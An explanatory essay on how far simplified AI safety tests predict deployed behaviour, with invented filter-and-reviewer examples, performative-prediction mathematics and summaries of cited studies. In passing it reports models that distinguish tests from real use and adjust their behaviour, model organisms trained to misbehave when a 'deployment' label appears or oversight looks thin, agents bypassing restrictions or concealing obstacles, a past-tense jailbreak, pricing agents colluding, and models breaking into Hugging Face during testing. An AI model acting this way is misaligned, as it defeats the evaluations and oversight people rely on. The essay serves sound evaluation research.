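# Testing AI safety measures in simplified scenarios that leave out slow change

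## What a simplified safety test holds fixed

AI safety testing measures how an AI system behaves and how well its safeguards against harm work, usually before public release. Companies and governments rely partly on the results when they decide whether to release a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review guided by over 100 experts, lists the usual methods. Benchmarks score a system on a fixed set of tasks, red teams act as attackers to find weaknesses, and field tests try the system where it will be used.

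In most of these tests, the tester picks the users or writes a script for them, decides who supervises, leaves competitors out, and stops after minutes or hours. Once the system is in use, its users, supervisors and competitors can all change, often slowly, and sometimes because of the measure being tested. How much can a simplified test show about what happens then?

### Terms

A *safety intervention* is anything people do to reduce harm from AI. Examples include a training method that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, a filter that blocks such requests, a law, a company's commitment to hold back a model above some level of capability, and a person who approves the actions of an agent (an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks with little supervision). This breadth matters because interventions operate in very different surroundings. A filter acts on text in a fraction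 of a second, while a law acts on companies that have lawyers and a year to decide how to respond.

In a *prescribed test*, the tester fixes the surroundings in advance, so they don't respond to the system or the intervention. For example, a tester might run a new filter over 1,000 recorded agent actions and assume that a human reviewer will catch a set share of whatever it lets through. In a *coupled evaluation*, the system, people, other agents and institutions can respond to one another over time. The tester might run the same filter in a real office for six months, while reviewers get used to it and users learn which requests it blocks, and count the harmful actions at the end.

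Climate modellers call sea temperatures "prescribed" when an atmosphere model receives them from outside, and call the model "coupled" when it runs together with an ocean model that responds to it. *Coupled ocean-atmosphere climate simulations compared with simulations using prescribed sea surface temperature* (Covey, AchutaRao and colleagues, 2003) uses observed temperatures from 1979 to 1994 as the prescribed ones. These vary over the years, but the simulated atmosphere does not affect them.

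A prescribed test can include change. For example, a tester can script a user who grows more demanding with every message, and the test remains prescribed as long as the script runs the same way whatever the AI does. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) formalizes this by defining an evaluation as a pair (D, μ), where D is a distribution of interactions and μ is the rule that scores the system's behaviour in them. The evaluation is static if D is fixed independently of the system's policy π (its way of choosing what to do), and dynamic if D depends on π because the other parties adapt to the system. Under this definition, adding more tasks or more varied ones to a static benchmark leaves it static as long as D remains independent of π.

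The same paper also raises a problem with trying to couple everything. The other parties form a model of the system, the system forms a model of them, and any practical evaluation has to cut off this regress somewhere. Coupling is therefore a matter of degree. For example, a six-month office trial lets the reviewers respond but holds the law and the competitors fixed.

A prescribed test leaves out slow variables and feedback. A *slow variable* is a quantity that barely changes during a short test but changes enough later to alter the result, such as a reviewer's vigilance or a user's skill. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) uses the term "temporal collapse" for mistaking short-term or AI-assisted performance for durable capability. For example, a student does well while using an AI tutor, and the tester concludes that the student has learned. *Feedback* occurs when an effect changes its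 own cause. If a filter works well, reviewers see fewer problems and become less careful, which changes how much good the filter does.

### The notation

The fast state *x* is everything that settles within a single test: which actions the agent proposes, which ones the filter blocks, and what the reviewer decides about the rest. The slow state *y* is here the reviewer's vigilance. The intervention *u* is 0 when absent and 1 when in place. H(*u*, *y*) is the harm that results once *x* has settled.

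Now let *y*₀ be the reviewer's vigilance at the time of the test, and suppose for the moment that it would stay there without the intervention. Let *y*₁ be the level the reviewer ends up with after living with the intervention. A prescribed test freezes *y* and measures

H(1, *y*₀) − H(0, *y*₀).

The full effect also lets *y* move, and it splits into two parts:

H(1, *y*₁) − H(0, *y*₀) = [H(1, *y*₀) − H(0, *y*₀)] + [H(1, *y*₁) − H(1, *y*₀)].

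The left-hand bracket is the direct effect, which is the prescribed test's result. The right-hand bracket is the intervention's effect through *y*, which is the harm at *y*₁ minus the harm at *y*₀, with the intervention in place both times. For small changes, the same split is dH/d*u* = ∂H/∂*u* + (∂H/∂*y*)(d*y*/d*u*). The last term is zero if harm does not depend on the slow state or if the intervention does not move the slow state. Either condition makes the prescribed test exact, but the second does so only if vigilance would have stayed constant without the intervention. If vigilance drifts for other reasons, the test can still get the size of the effect wrong.

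### An invented example: a filter and a reviewer

In an invented example, an AI agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. A human reviewer checks all of them and catches 80% of the harmful ones, so 2 get through. The company then adds a filter that removes 60% of the harmful actions before the reviewer sees them. That leaves 4, and if the reviewer still catches 80%, 0.8 get through on average. A prescribed test would show a fall from 2 to 0.8.

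But suppose the reviewer becomes less careful after seeing fewer problems, and catches only 40% of the harmful actions. Of the 4 left by the filter, 2.4 then get through, compared with 2 when there is no filter. In the notation above, the direct effect is −1.2, the effect through *y* is +1.6, and the full effect is +0.4.

The filter cuts the harmful actions that reach the reviewer by a factor of 2.5, from 10 to 4, so it stops helping once the reviewer's miss rate rises by the same factor, from 20% to 50%. At that point 2 of the 4 get through, as many as before. A filter that removed 90% would leave only 1 harmful action, so even a reviewer who missed everything would let through fewer than the original 2. A filter that makes the reviewer less attentive can therefore do net harm only if it catches a smaller share of harmful actions than the reviewer originally did.

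A real reviewer might also become less careful when problems are rare. People miss rare things more often than common ones, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate four-fold. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) also found the effect outside the laboratory. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary work over nine months, then had six radiologists read all 100 together. The radiologists missed a much higher share of the cancers in ordinary work. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy.

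This evidence supports the direction of the effect in the invented example more than its size. In the baggage task, targets became fifty times rarer but the miss rate rose only four-fold. By the break-even rule, a filter that changed in the same way would still have a clear net benefit. On those figures, rarity alone makes a filter less useful than it looks, but not harmful.

Reviewers of AI may also relax because checking stops seeming worth the time. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One described examining the system's work at first and then, once it was clearly doing a good job, handing the job over and becoming "mindless". Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a rational worker who checks AI output for errors and weighs the time spent checking against the harm from an error that slips through. If the AI's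 error rate is below a certain threshold, checking isn't worth the time. Above that threshold, a worker who checks optimally lets errors through at exactly the threshold rate, however good the AI is, because the worker responds to each improvement in the AI by checking less.

With the invented numbers, the model's reviewer catches 80% of harmful actions when 1% of actions are harmful. That lets through 0.2% of all actions, which sets the threshold. The filter reduces the harmful share to about 0.4%, and the reviewer's best response is then to catch half of those. The same 0.2% gets through, so the filter saves the reviewer time but doesn't improve safety. If the reviewer is slightly overconfident and believes the remaining rate is 0.33% when it is 0.4%, they catch only 40% and let through the 2.4 harmful actions per 1,000 seen in the bad case.

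So, in theory, review can fail to filter out errors even when the reviewer isn't lazy. The model assumes that the chance of finding an error follows a particular mathematical curve and that workers weigh costs correctly, and Lijo has no new data on people. His one experiment used an AI reviewer. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts when told that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, compared with none when it knew the true rate.

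### Wrong size, wrong ranking, wrong sign

Freezing the slow state can lead to three errors, some of which matter more than others. To compare them, suppose the company could train its reviewer to catch 85% instead of 80%, rather than add the filter, and that 1.5 harmful actions would then get through. This example is also invented, and it assumes that the training lasts. In the prescribed test, only 0.8 get through with the filter, so the filter looks better. The actual outcome depends on where the reviewer's catch rate settles once the filter is in place.

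| Reviewer's catch rate with the filter | Harmful actions that get through | What the prescribed test got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8 | Nothing |
| 70% | 1.2 | Size: the filter prevents 0.8, not 1.2 |
| 60% | 1.6 | Size and ranking: training would have been better |
| 50% | 2.0 | Size and ranking: the filter achieves nothing |
| 40% | 2.4 | Size, ranking and sign: the filter does harm |

An error of *size* means that the intervention helps, but by more or less than the test showed. Many decisions would be the same despite this error. A company that would install the filter for any benefit does not need to know whether it prevents 1.2 harmful actions or 0.8, but a regulator with a fixed limit on acceptable harm does.

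A *ranking* error occurs when the test picks the worse of two interventions. This can happen even when both help, as in the 60% row, so checking that each one works will not reveal the error. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) gives another example, based on a model rather than a study of people, in which sending more of an agent's actions to a human for approval can be the less safe policy because the human tires.

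An error of *sign* means that an intervention meant to reduce harm increases it. This is a ranking error in which one of the two options is doing nothing. It is the most serious kind because doing nothing is always possible and usually takes fewer resources.

The cause of the drift also matters. Suppose the reviewer's vigilance falls for reasons unrelated to the filter, such as fatigue after a long year, and the catch rate would be 60% with or without the filter. Then 4 harmful actions get through without the filter and 1.6 with it. The prescribed test correctly shows that the filter helps, but understates the benefit. In this example, only a decline caused by the filter itself can make the filter harmful. Testers therefore have reason to look first for changes that the intervention causes, rather than worry about everything that might change after release.

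### The gap between tests and use

There is good evidence that test results carry over poorly to use, but not all of it is evidence about slow change. Bengio and colleagues, whose review covers work published before December 2025, use the term "evaluation gap" for the problem that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world. In social science terms, the tests lack *external validity*, meaning that their results do not reliably hold outside the test conditions. Bengio and colleagues give three reasons for the gap.

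Many benchmarks do not measure what they claim to. A model may use shortcuts to answer multiple-choice questions, or underperform when tested. Even when a benchmark is sound, its scores can fail to predict behaviour. In one study, models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. In a medical setting, models with strong scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. Nobody can foresee every way a system will fail. Researchers got past some models' safety training just by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

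Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. This *evaluation awareness* may change how a model behaves during a test.

Hardly any of these failures need time to develop. The warm models were presumably unreliable as soon as the researchers had tuned them, and a prescribed test with better questions could have caught them. The past-tense trick works just as well in a laboratory. These cases show that testers often hold the wrong things fixed or ask the wrong questions, but they do not show that a reviewer grew careless or that a competitor cut corners in response to a safeguard. A developer could close this part of the gap completely and still be caught out by the filter in the example above.

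The review has less evidence on the slow part. It cites early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system without enough scrutiny. This is the kind of change in *y* that the example assumes. The review also describes evidence as particularly sparse for risks that arise when AI interacts with social and institutional systems such as schools, hospitals and finance. So the evaluation gap is real, but we don't know how much of it comes from slow feedback.

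People who accept all of this still disagree about what to do. Some defend the simplified test because holding the surroundings fixed shows what an intervention itself does, while people may learn nothing from a trial in which everything changes at once. Others want to judge the whole interacting system, since that is what the public will live with. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* takes this position. A third group treats the simplified test as a forecast, written down before release and checked against what happens afterwards.

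## The case for simplified tests

People who defend prescribed tests can accept that reviewers tire and users adapt. They argue that when everything changes at once, a tester learns whether harm rose or fell but not why. Suppose the company in the filter example skips the prescribed test and only counts harmful actions over six months. It sees the rise from 2 to 2.4 and might conclude that the filter doesn't work. If it also ran the prescribed test, it would know that the filter helps and that the reviewer's lapse caused the rise. It should then keep the filter and do something about the reviewer.

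### Isolating a cause

In *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger, Schiefer and colleagues (2023) made this kind of argument for studying AI systems that deceive the people who train them. They had almost no real cases to learn from, so they proposed creating some. A "model organism" is a model that researchers have deliberately given a particular failing. In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Evan Hubinger compares this approach to mouse studies, in which scientists create a disease in the laboratory to understand it.

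In one proposed experiment, researchers begin every training conversation with an instruction to tell users that the AI hates them, and they label the conversation as training. The model gets a private scratchpad for its reasoning. The researchers then reward it for helpful and harmless answers, which means rewarding it for ignoring the instruction. Finally, they change the label to "deployment" and see whether the model starts to obey. Nobody would release a model like this, but if its behaviour changes when only the label has changed, the researchers know that the label is the cause. They can then vary other factors, such as how much the model knows about its situation or how often training rewarded the wrong behaviour, to find which combinations produce the failure.

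Hubinger and colleagues accept that this makes the tests less realistic. They describe the least realistic demonstrations as "merely existence proofs", which show that a behaviour is possible but not that it is likely. They plan to start with "maximal spoonfeeding" and gradually withdraw the help. How much help it still takes to produce a failure then gives a rough idea of how far away that failure is.

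Later work has added controls. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) uses five misbehaving models, each with one fault that appears only when the model's instructions suggest little oversight. For example, one model stops partway through a list of tasks, and another leaves out a danger that the user has mentioned. Each has a control model trained on the same user prompts but with well-behaved answers, so a difference between the two should come from the answers. Natural failures are much harder to trace to a cause, because researchers often don't know whether the model is really misaligned and struggle to rule out other explanations. For this reason, *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) also tests its training method on induced failures.

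Holding the scenario fixed doesn't guarantee that a test isolates anything. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the UK's AI Security Institute has complained that many tests for scheming lack control conditions. A test's results can also depend on how researchers trained the model organism. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a finding that this dependence is strong and unpredictable in studies of such models' inner workings.

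### Repeating the test on new models

A tester can run the same tasks with the same scoring on the next model, so any change in the score beyond chance comes from the model. In live use, the users and their tasks change too, which makes it harder to tell whether the model caused a difference.

OpenAI writes in *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) that the main purpose of its fixed tests, which it calls "static evals", is to track progress and regressions across model generations. When staff find a way a model fails, they often build a set of tasks around it. The tests for GPT-6.2, for example, check whether agents bypass explicit restrictions, conceal obstacles from users, expose sensitive data or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. A regression can lead to a change in the product. As Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that the GPT-6.2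 models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safety training), and that it had adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse.

Fixed tests also work across companies. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models.

OpenAI acknowledges that a test is only a proxy for how a model will behave, because nobody can put the model in every situation it might meet. Its static tests also start from failures it already knows about, and it is still extending them to longer interactions and more realistic work. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published in July 2026, describes a gap in coverage that OpenAI found while staff were using a model built for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the pre-release tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures.

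Evaluation awareness is another limit. OpenAI's models increasingly reason about how someone will grade or oversee them, which OpenAI calls "metagaming". This can raise or lower a test score. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a comparison of six models, all of which respected warnings less often in the test than in similar real use. However, OpenAI reports that models with better test scores still tended to do better in use. The test therefore underestimated how often the models respect warnings, but its scores still gave some information about their ranking, which is what someone choosing between models needs.

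The concession that most threatens repeatability is that a test environment that fooled one generation of models may look artificial to the next, in which case identical tasks no longer amount to the same test. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he reads similar scores from a newer model as a sign of losing ground. OpenAI's answer is to keep making the tests more realistic, but every improvement changes the test, so OpenAI would have to rerun the older models to compare them with newer ones.

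For these reasons OpenAI doesn't rely on static tests alone. It also monitors models during training and internal use, replays real conversations with new models, and has AI agents search for failures by changing the tasks as they go. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report that accompanies the model, warns that observing no failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The December account includes little about slow change in people, and discusses changing users mainly because they make models harder to compare.

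### Staging rare and dangerous situations

Some failures are so rare that watching real use would reveal almost nothing about them. Suppose an agent comes across an unguarded password once in 100,000 tasks and misuses it one time in ten. A company that watched a million real tasks would expect to see one misuse. A tester who staged the situation 100 times would expect to see ten, without putting any real password at risk.

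According to VentureBeat, Anthropic said its side of the 2025 exercise was meant to find out what models would try "when given the opportunity", not how likely such opportunities were. It is sensible to study these questions separately, but someone still has to estimate how often the opportunity arises. That frequency can itself change slowly, since a company that comes to trust its agents may give them access to more passwords.

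Staged tests may be the only option for robots. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) points out that systematically testing situations in which a robot might injure someone is neither ethical nor legal. The survey also acknowledges that safety guarantees from virtual tests often fail outside the laboratory. Simulators represent human behaviour and long interactions poorly, but a prescribed test tends to leave these out anyway.

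A simulated danger is harmless only if the model stays inside the test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing, Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*.

### Little time and little access

Evaluators often can't run anything more elaborate than a simplified test. Some told Axios that they used to get weeks with a model before its release and now get days. Many share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon hit its usage limit. Larger tests also need more computing power, and good test material can be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said that one unpublished software vulnerability can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Under these conditions, a tester can run a fixed set of tasks but not a six-month trial in an office.

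A six-month trial might also outlast the model. OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and by early December it was discussing its tests of GPT-6.2. A trial that began with GPT-6 Astra's release would have been half finished by then.

This argument is strong for tests of the model itself but weaker for tests of the people overseeing it, because a reviewer who has grown careless doesn't become careful again when the company installs a new version. Six months of observing reviewers could still be useful two models later. Evaluators' limited access could also change. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation organisation METR, told Axios that testers get short windows and limited access because they depend on companies' goodwill. If a law guaranteed access, evaluators would have less reason to settle for quick tests.

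### Putting a bound on slow change

A prescribed test can sometimes deal with a slow variable without following it over time. The tester fixes the variable at its worst possible level and measures the harm there. Call that level *y*_w. The argument needs two conditions:

- Harm never falls as the slow variable gets worse.
- In real use, the slow variable never gets worse than *y*_w.

Let *y*₁ again be the level that the slow variable reaches after people have lived with the intervention. Since the variable can't get worse than *y*_w, *y*₁ is either equal to *y*_w or better. And since harm never falls as the variable worsens, the harm at *y*₁ can't exceed the harm at *y*_w:

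H(1, *y*₁) ≤ H(1, *y*_w).

The right-hand side is an upper bound on the harm in real use. The tester can measure this bound in a short test without knowing how quickly or why the slow variable changes.

In the filter example, the worst reviewer catches none of the 4 harmful actions that the 60% filter misses. So however much the reviewer's vigilance changes, at most 4 harmful actions get through per 1,000.

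Whether the bound of 4 is useful depends on the decision. If a regulator allows 5, the company can install the filter without studying its reviewer. But suppose the reviewer would go on letting 2 through without the filter, and the company wants to know whether the filter is better than nothing. The bound is too loose to show this, because the helpful outcome of 0.8 and the harmful one of 2.4 are both below 4. The 90% filter's bound of 1 is below 2, which shows that this filter helps.

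The tester can tighten the bound by showing that the reviewers' catch rate never falls to 0%. If they always catch at least 55%, at most 1.8 of the 4 get through, and the 60% filter is certain to help too. But establishing such a minimum means watching real reviewers for a long time, which the bound was supposed to make unnecessary.

Harm doesn't always rise as vigilance falls. Suppose that reviewers can edit the agent's actions as well as block them, and that a tired reviewer catches 20% of the harmful actions but makes one harmless action harmful through a careless edit. Of the 4 harmful actions that the filter missed, 3.2 get through, and the bad edit brings the total to 4.2. That is more than the 4 that would get through with no reviewer, which was supposed to be the maximum. A tester could find such cases by trying several levels of vigilance instead of only the lowest.

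The worst level can also be hard to know. A catch rate can't fall below 0%, but other slow variables have no such limit. If the company trusts the filter and gives the agent riskier work, the agent might take 20 harmful actions instead of 10, and 8 would get past the filter. Users might also learn to word their requests so that the filter misses them. To keep the bound valid, the tester has to fix these variables at their worst levels too. But if the filter and the reviewer both catch nothing at their worst, the bound is the total number of harmful actions the agent takes. The method therefore works best when harm depends on one or two slow variables with known limits.

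Some real tests use deliberately hard cases. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI used difficult conversations from real use in which its existing models had not yet given ideal answers, and it warned that the error rates were "not representative of average production traffic". These rates probably overstate how often the model fails in ordinary conversations, but they are not necessarily upper bounds, because a new model may encounter worse cases than those that were hard for earlier models.

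### Asking a model what it would do

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, make a criticism that might seem to discredit all simplified tests. They object to describing a situation to a language model in a few sentences, asking what it would do or what would be right, and treating safe answers as evidence that it will behave safely in use. In one of their examples, the model is a babysitter and has to choose between keeping a child safe and exposing the child to something lethal.

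That inference assumes that a model's answers about described situations carry over to what it does in real ones when it has a scaffold. A scaffold is the software that turns a language model into an agent by giving it tools, memory and a stream of information. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call this assumption "scaffold-generalization".

Critics doubt simplified tests such as questionnaires for several reasons. A questionnaire might state outright that a new version will replace the model tomorrow, then ask whether the model would secretly copy itself. A real agent would have to work out that fact from a cheerful email about an upgrade, mixed in with lunch plans and a fire safety policy. It would also have no list of options, and could build a harmful plan from small steps that each look innocent. It would see the results of each step and adjust, and its scaffold would prompt it to plan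 and remember.

Models that refuse harmful requests in a chat often carry them out as agents. In a separate study, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not when it acted as an agent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, who cite these findings, call the evidence preliminary and the question open, but it is enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who uses a questionnaire to vouch for an agent.

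The critique is of asking models what they would do instead of watching what they do, so it doesn't apply to many simplified tests. Even a questionnaire, if it is good, may still be valid for narrow risks that arise in chat, where the answer is itself the behaviour. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young consider tests substantially better when they give an agent tools and record what it does, because testers don't have to infer its actions from its answers. They name AgentHarm, which checks whether agents carry out harmful requests. In such tests, the tester can still prescribe the tools, the emails and the stopping point, and can observe the agent in surroundings that never change.

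Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young even recommend a simplified experiment as a check on other tests. The tester runs a safety test on model organisms that are known to misbehave. If the test doesn't flag them often enough, it isn't measuring what it's meant to measure.

Watching an agent doesn't answer everything in their critique. Customers put the same model into many different scaffolds, so good behaviour in one may not carry over to another. Some problems may also emerge only late in an exchange, so OpenAI has added tests in which simulated users respond to the model over extended conversations about subjects such as self-harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also set aside how an AI's outputs lead to harm, which depends on the surroundings. The reviewer's vigilance is part of those surroundings, so a test could meet all the two writers' demands for realism about the agent and still miss the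 rise from 0.8 to 2.4.

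## The case for judging the whole interacting system

In the filter example, the same filter reduces harm if the reviewer stays careful and increases it if the reviewer's catch rate falls to 40%. People who want to judge the whole system conclude that safety is a property of the system in use, including the people around it, so testing one part cannot certify that the system is safe.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* describes a hypothetical case in which three rival AI booking systems learn to make phantom reservations so that their own users always get a seat. The restaurants' AI systems respond by overbooking. Diners end up with nowhere to eat while tables stand empty in fully booked restaurants. Each system did what its designers asked, so testing them one at a time would find no fault.

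"No test of a part" is slightly too strong. A test of the 90% filter alone can show that it helps, however careless the reviewer becomes, as long as the agent doesn't take more harmful actions than before. But such bounds are often too loose to base a decision on, so the argument still applies in many cases.

### Who adapts, and how

*Solipsistic Superintelligence* is a position paper that argues for a direction of research and reports no new experiments. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues published it at the machine learning conference ICML 2026. They argue that after a system is released, its own policy helps shape the situations it faces, as in a dynamic evaluation, because three kinds of party adapt to it.

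People change their behaviour and sometimes lose skills. Trivedi and colleagues cite studies in which habitual GPS users formed weaker mental maps and writers with auto-complete used a less varied vocabulary. Institutions change their rules, usually more slowly but with longer-lasting effects. For example, universities responded to plagiarism detectors with new honour codes and compulsory checks, and students looked for ways to evade detection. Other algorithms adapt too. Pricing algorithms and agents built on language models have both learned, without being instructed to collude, to charge more than a competitive market would allow.

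These examples are good evidence that people, institutions and algorithms respond to new systems, but weaker evidence about safety testing. Many involve older technology, few involve a safety intervention, and they generally don't compare a static test's result with what happened later to show how wrong the test was.

Trivedi and colleagues also offer a proof. They call a system "self-undermining" if adjustments that improve its performance on fixed historical data make it perform worse in use. As with the filter, they split the effect of an adjustment into a direct part and a part that comes through other parties' responses. The second part outweighs the first if the responses harm performance and are large enough. The proof is sound, but a sceptic would dispute both of these assumptions. Responses can help, as when attackers give up, and a harmful response can be small. For example, the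 filter is still useful if the reviewer's catch rate falls from 80% to 70%.

### More than one place to settle

Even if everyone knew how strongly people respond, the outcome could depend on where they started. Suppose an office has ten reviewers, and each works carefully as long as at least five of the other nine do. They will all stay careful if they all start that way, and they will all stay careless if none of them starts out careful. Both states are equilibria, meaning they persist once people reach them.

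Suppose the company installs a filter and some reviewers relax. If three do, they still see seven careful colleagues and soon become careful again. If six do, the four who are still careful see only three others, so they relax too, and the office stays careless even if the company removes the filter.

Trivedi and colleagues argue that AI systems can tip societies from one equilibrium to another, and that the timing and scale of a release, or the design of an interface, may determine which equilibrium follows. They measure the risk as the welfare at the old equilibrium minus the welfare at the new one. This risk can be positive even if the AI system does nothing its designers would object to. Leaving the new equilibrium may be hard because people have formed habits and built infrastructure around it.

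The mathematics allows two equilibria, but whether a particular office or market has them has to be checked by observation. Multiple equilibria also make coupled evaluation harder. One office might happen to lose three careful reviewers during a six-month trial while the next loses six, so the company would need to run trials in many offices with different starting points before it knew the risk. Trivedi and colleagues accept that a single run of a dynamic evaluation is only an isolated demonstration.

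### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out the mathematics of one such feedback loop in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction "performative" if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a model ranks a patient as high-risk, so a doctor treats the patient, and the patient stays well.

Let θ be the model's settings and *z* the data that the model meets. In ordinary machine learning, *z* comes from the same distribution whatever θ is. Here it comes from D(θ), which depends on the model in use. If ℓ(*z*; θ) is the loss from using θ when the data turn out to be *z*, the performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

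PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*z*; θ)], with *z* drawn from D(θ).

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) compares two kinds of model that a developer might aim for. DPR(θ, D(θ′)) is the average loss of θ on data that θ′ brought about.

- A model θ_S is *stable* if PR(θ_S) ≤ DPR(θ, D(θ_S)) for every θ. No other model does better on the data that θ_S produced, so retraining on those data returns the same model.
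- A model θ_O is *optimal* if PR(θ_O) ≤ DPR(θ, D(θ)) for every θ. No other model does better when each one meets the data that it would itself produce.

An invented example with one variable shows the difference. A company sets aside θ hours a day to review harmful requests, each of which takes an hour. More review puts some people off, so *z* = 30 − 0.5θ requests arrive each day. A mismatch between hours and requests costs ½(θ − *z*)², and every harmful request costs a further 9 even if someone reviews it:

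ℓ(*z*; θ) = ½(θ − *z*)² + 9*z*.

Each morning the company "retrains" by matching its hours to the previous day's requests. It starts with no review, and 30 requests arrive. It then sets aside 30 hours and gets 15 requests, so it cuts back to 15 hours and gets 22.5. Each swing is half the size of the one before, so hours and requests both settle at 20, the stable point, where the loss is 180.

The optimal choice is 22 hours, because only 19 requests then arrive and the loss is 4.5 + 171 = 175.5. The company never discovers this by retraining, because the number of requests in its data is fixed at 20, and with 20 requests the loss at 22 hours would be 182. A prescribed test on those data would also wrongly rank 20 hours above 22.

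Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model under conditions on three quantities:

- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss as θ changes, and it must be above zero.
- β is the most that the slope of the loss in θ can change when *z* changes by one unit.
- L is the most that the data distribution can move when θ changes by one unit.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most ρ = Lβ/γ, so the process converges if ρ < 1. In the example, γ and β are both 1 and L is 0.5, which gives the halving. Suppose people instead responded three times as strongly, with *z* = 50 − 1.5θ. The stable point would still be 20, but ρ would be 1.5. A company that started at 22 hours would move to 17, then 24.5, 13.25 and 30.1, further from 20 each time. Both versions contain feedback, and the first settles only because people respond less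 strongly.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that retraining loses its guarantee if any of the conditions fails. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, say that the assumed limits on people's responses often don't hold in practice. For example, if doctors treat everyone above a certain predicted risk, a tiny change in the prediction can abruptly change what happens to a patient.

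With a sharp threshold, there may be no stable model. Suppose 30 requests arrive when the company reviews for less than 20 hours, and 10 arrive otherwise. Then 10 hours of review brings 30 requests and 30 hours brings 10, so the company alternates between 10 and 30 hours forever.

Farina and Perdomo's solution is to pick at random from a mixture of models. For losses of the kind used here, some mixture is always as close to stable as the developer wants, meaning that no single model would have done noticeably better on the data the mixture produced. In the threshold example, the company could toss a coin each day to choose between reviewing for 20 hours and slightly less. But this mixture costs about 230 a day, while always reviewing for 20 hours costs 140. Since a stable arrangement can be bad, a coupled trial that ends when everything has settled doesn't show that the company has settled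 on a good one.

Other methods look for the optimum directly. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes some that estimate how performative risk changes with θ, which requires learning how people respond. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) finds that minimising this risk changes how the population develops, and that the effects compound over repeated releases. In the example, the change is a fall in harmful requests, but a model could also reduce its errors by making people more predictable.

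Both approaches need repeated releases, which developers can make only so often. Farina and Perdomo give the example of a social media platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can release a new model only a few dozen times a year. The number of releases their method needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of adjustable settings, and they prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when the developer wants high accuracy. Their method might therefore be practical for a filter with one threshold, but not for a language model with billions of settings.

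### Harms that build up in conversation

Some harms may not appear in any single output. In *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025) imagine a college student who talks to an AI companion every day for months. Each reply passes a standard safety test, but the student slowly becomes dependent on the companion and lets it shape their decisions.

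Ibrahim and colleagues find three faults in existing tests. Most tests cover only one prompt and one reply. They treat all users as alike, although people use models differently and some models refuse dangerous requests more or less often depending on who the user appears to be. They also score what the model writes, when the harm lies in its effect on someone, so a tester can find manipulative language without knowing whether it manipulated anyone.

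One proposal is to build tests around what users want from a model and how they work with it, then measure changes in users' beliefs, behaviour and dependence. Testers also have to choose how to involve people. Logs of real conversations are realistic and plentiful, but a controlled experiment is better at showing that the model caused a change. Simulating users is a cheaper option, provided testers check the results against those from real users.

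The student is hypothetical, and some of the paper's evidence concerns a much shorter timescale. In one study it cites, models sometimes expressed human-like desires only after a few turns of conversation. A prescribed test can detect that with a longer script, but it can't detect dependence that takes months to form, because a scripted user can't become dependent.

Ibrahim and colleagues also concede that once experiments with people have linked a pattern in a model's behaviour to a real harm, testers can look for that pattern with a quick static test. They wouldn't have to follow students for months every time a company releases a model. But the link could weaken as people get used to AI companions, so someone would have to recheck it from time to time.

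### What a person and a model achieve together

Misuse has a similar problem, since a dangerous answer matters only if someone can act on it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, want testers to measure "harmful capability uplift", which is how much a model adds to the harm a person could do with existing tools such as a search engine. They recommend comparing people without the model, the model without people, and both together. If H, AI and HAI are the three scores, then

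U = HAI / H and S = HAI / max(H, AI).

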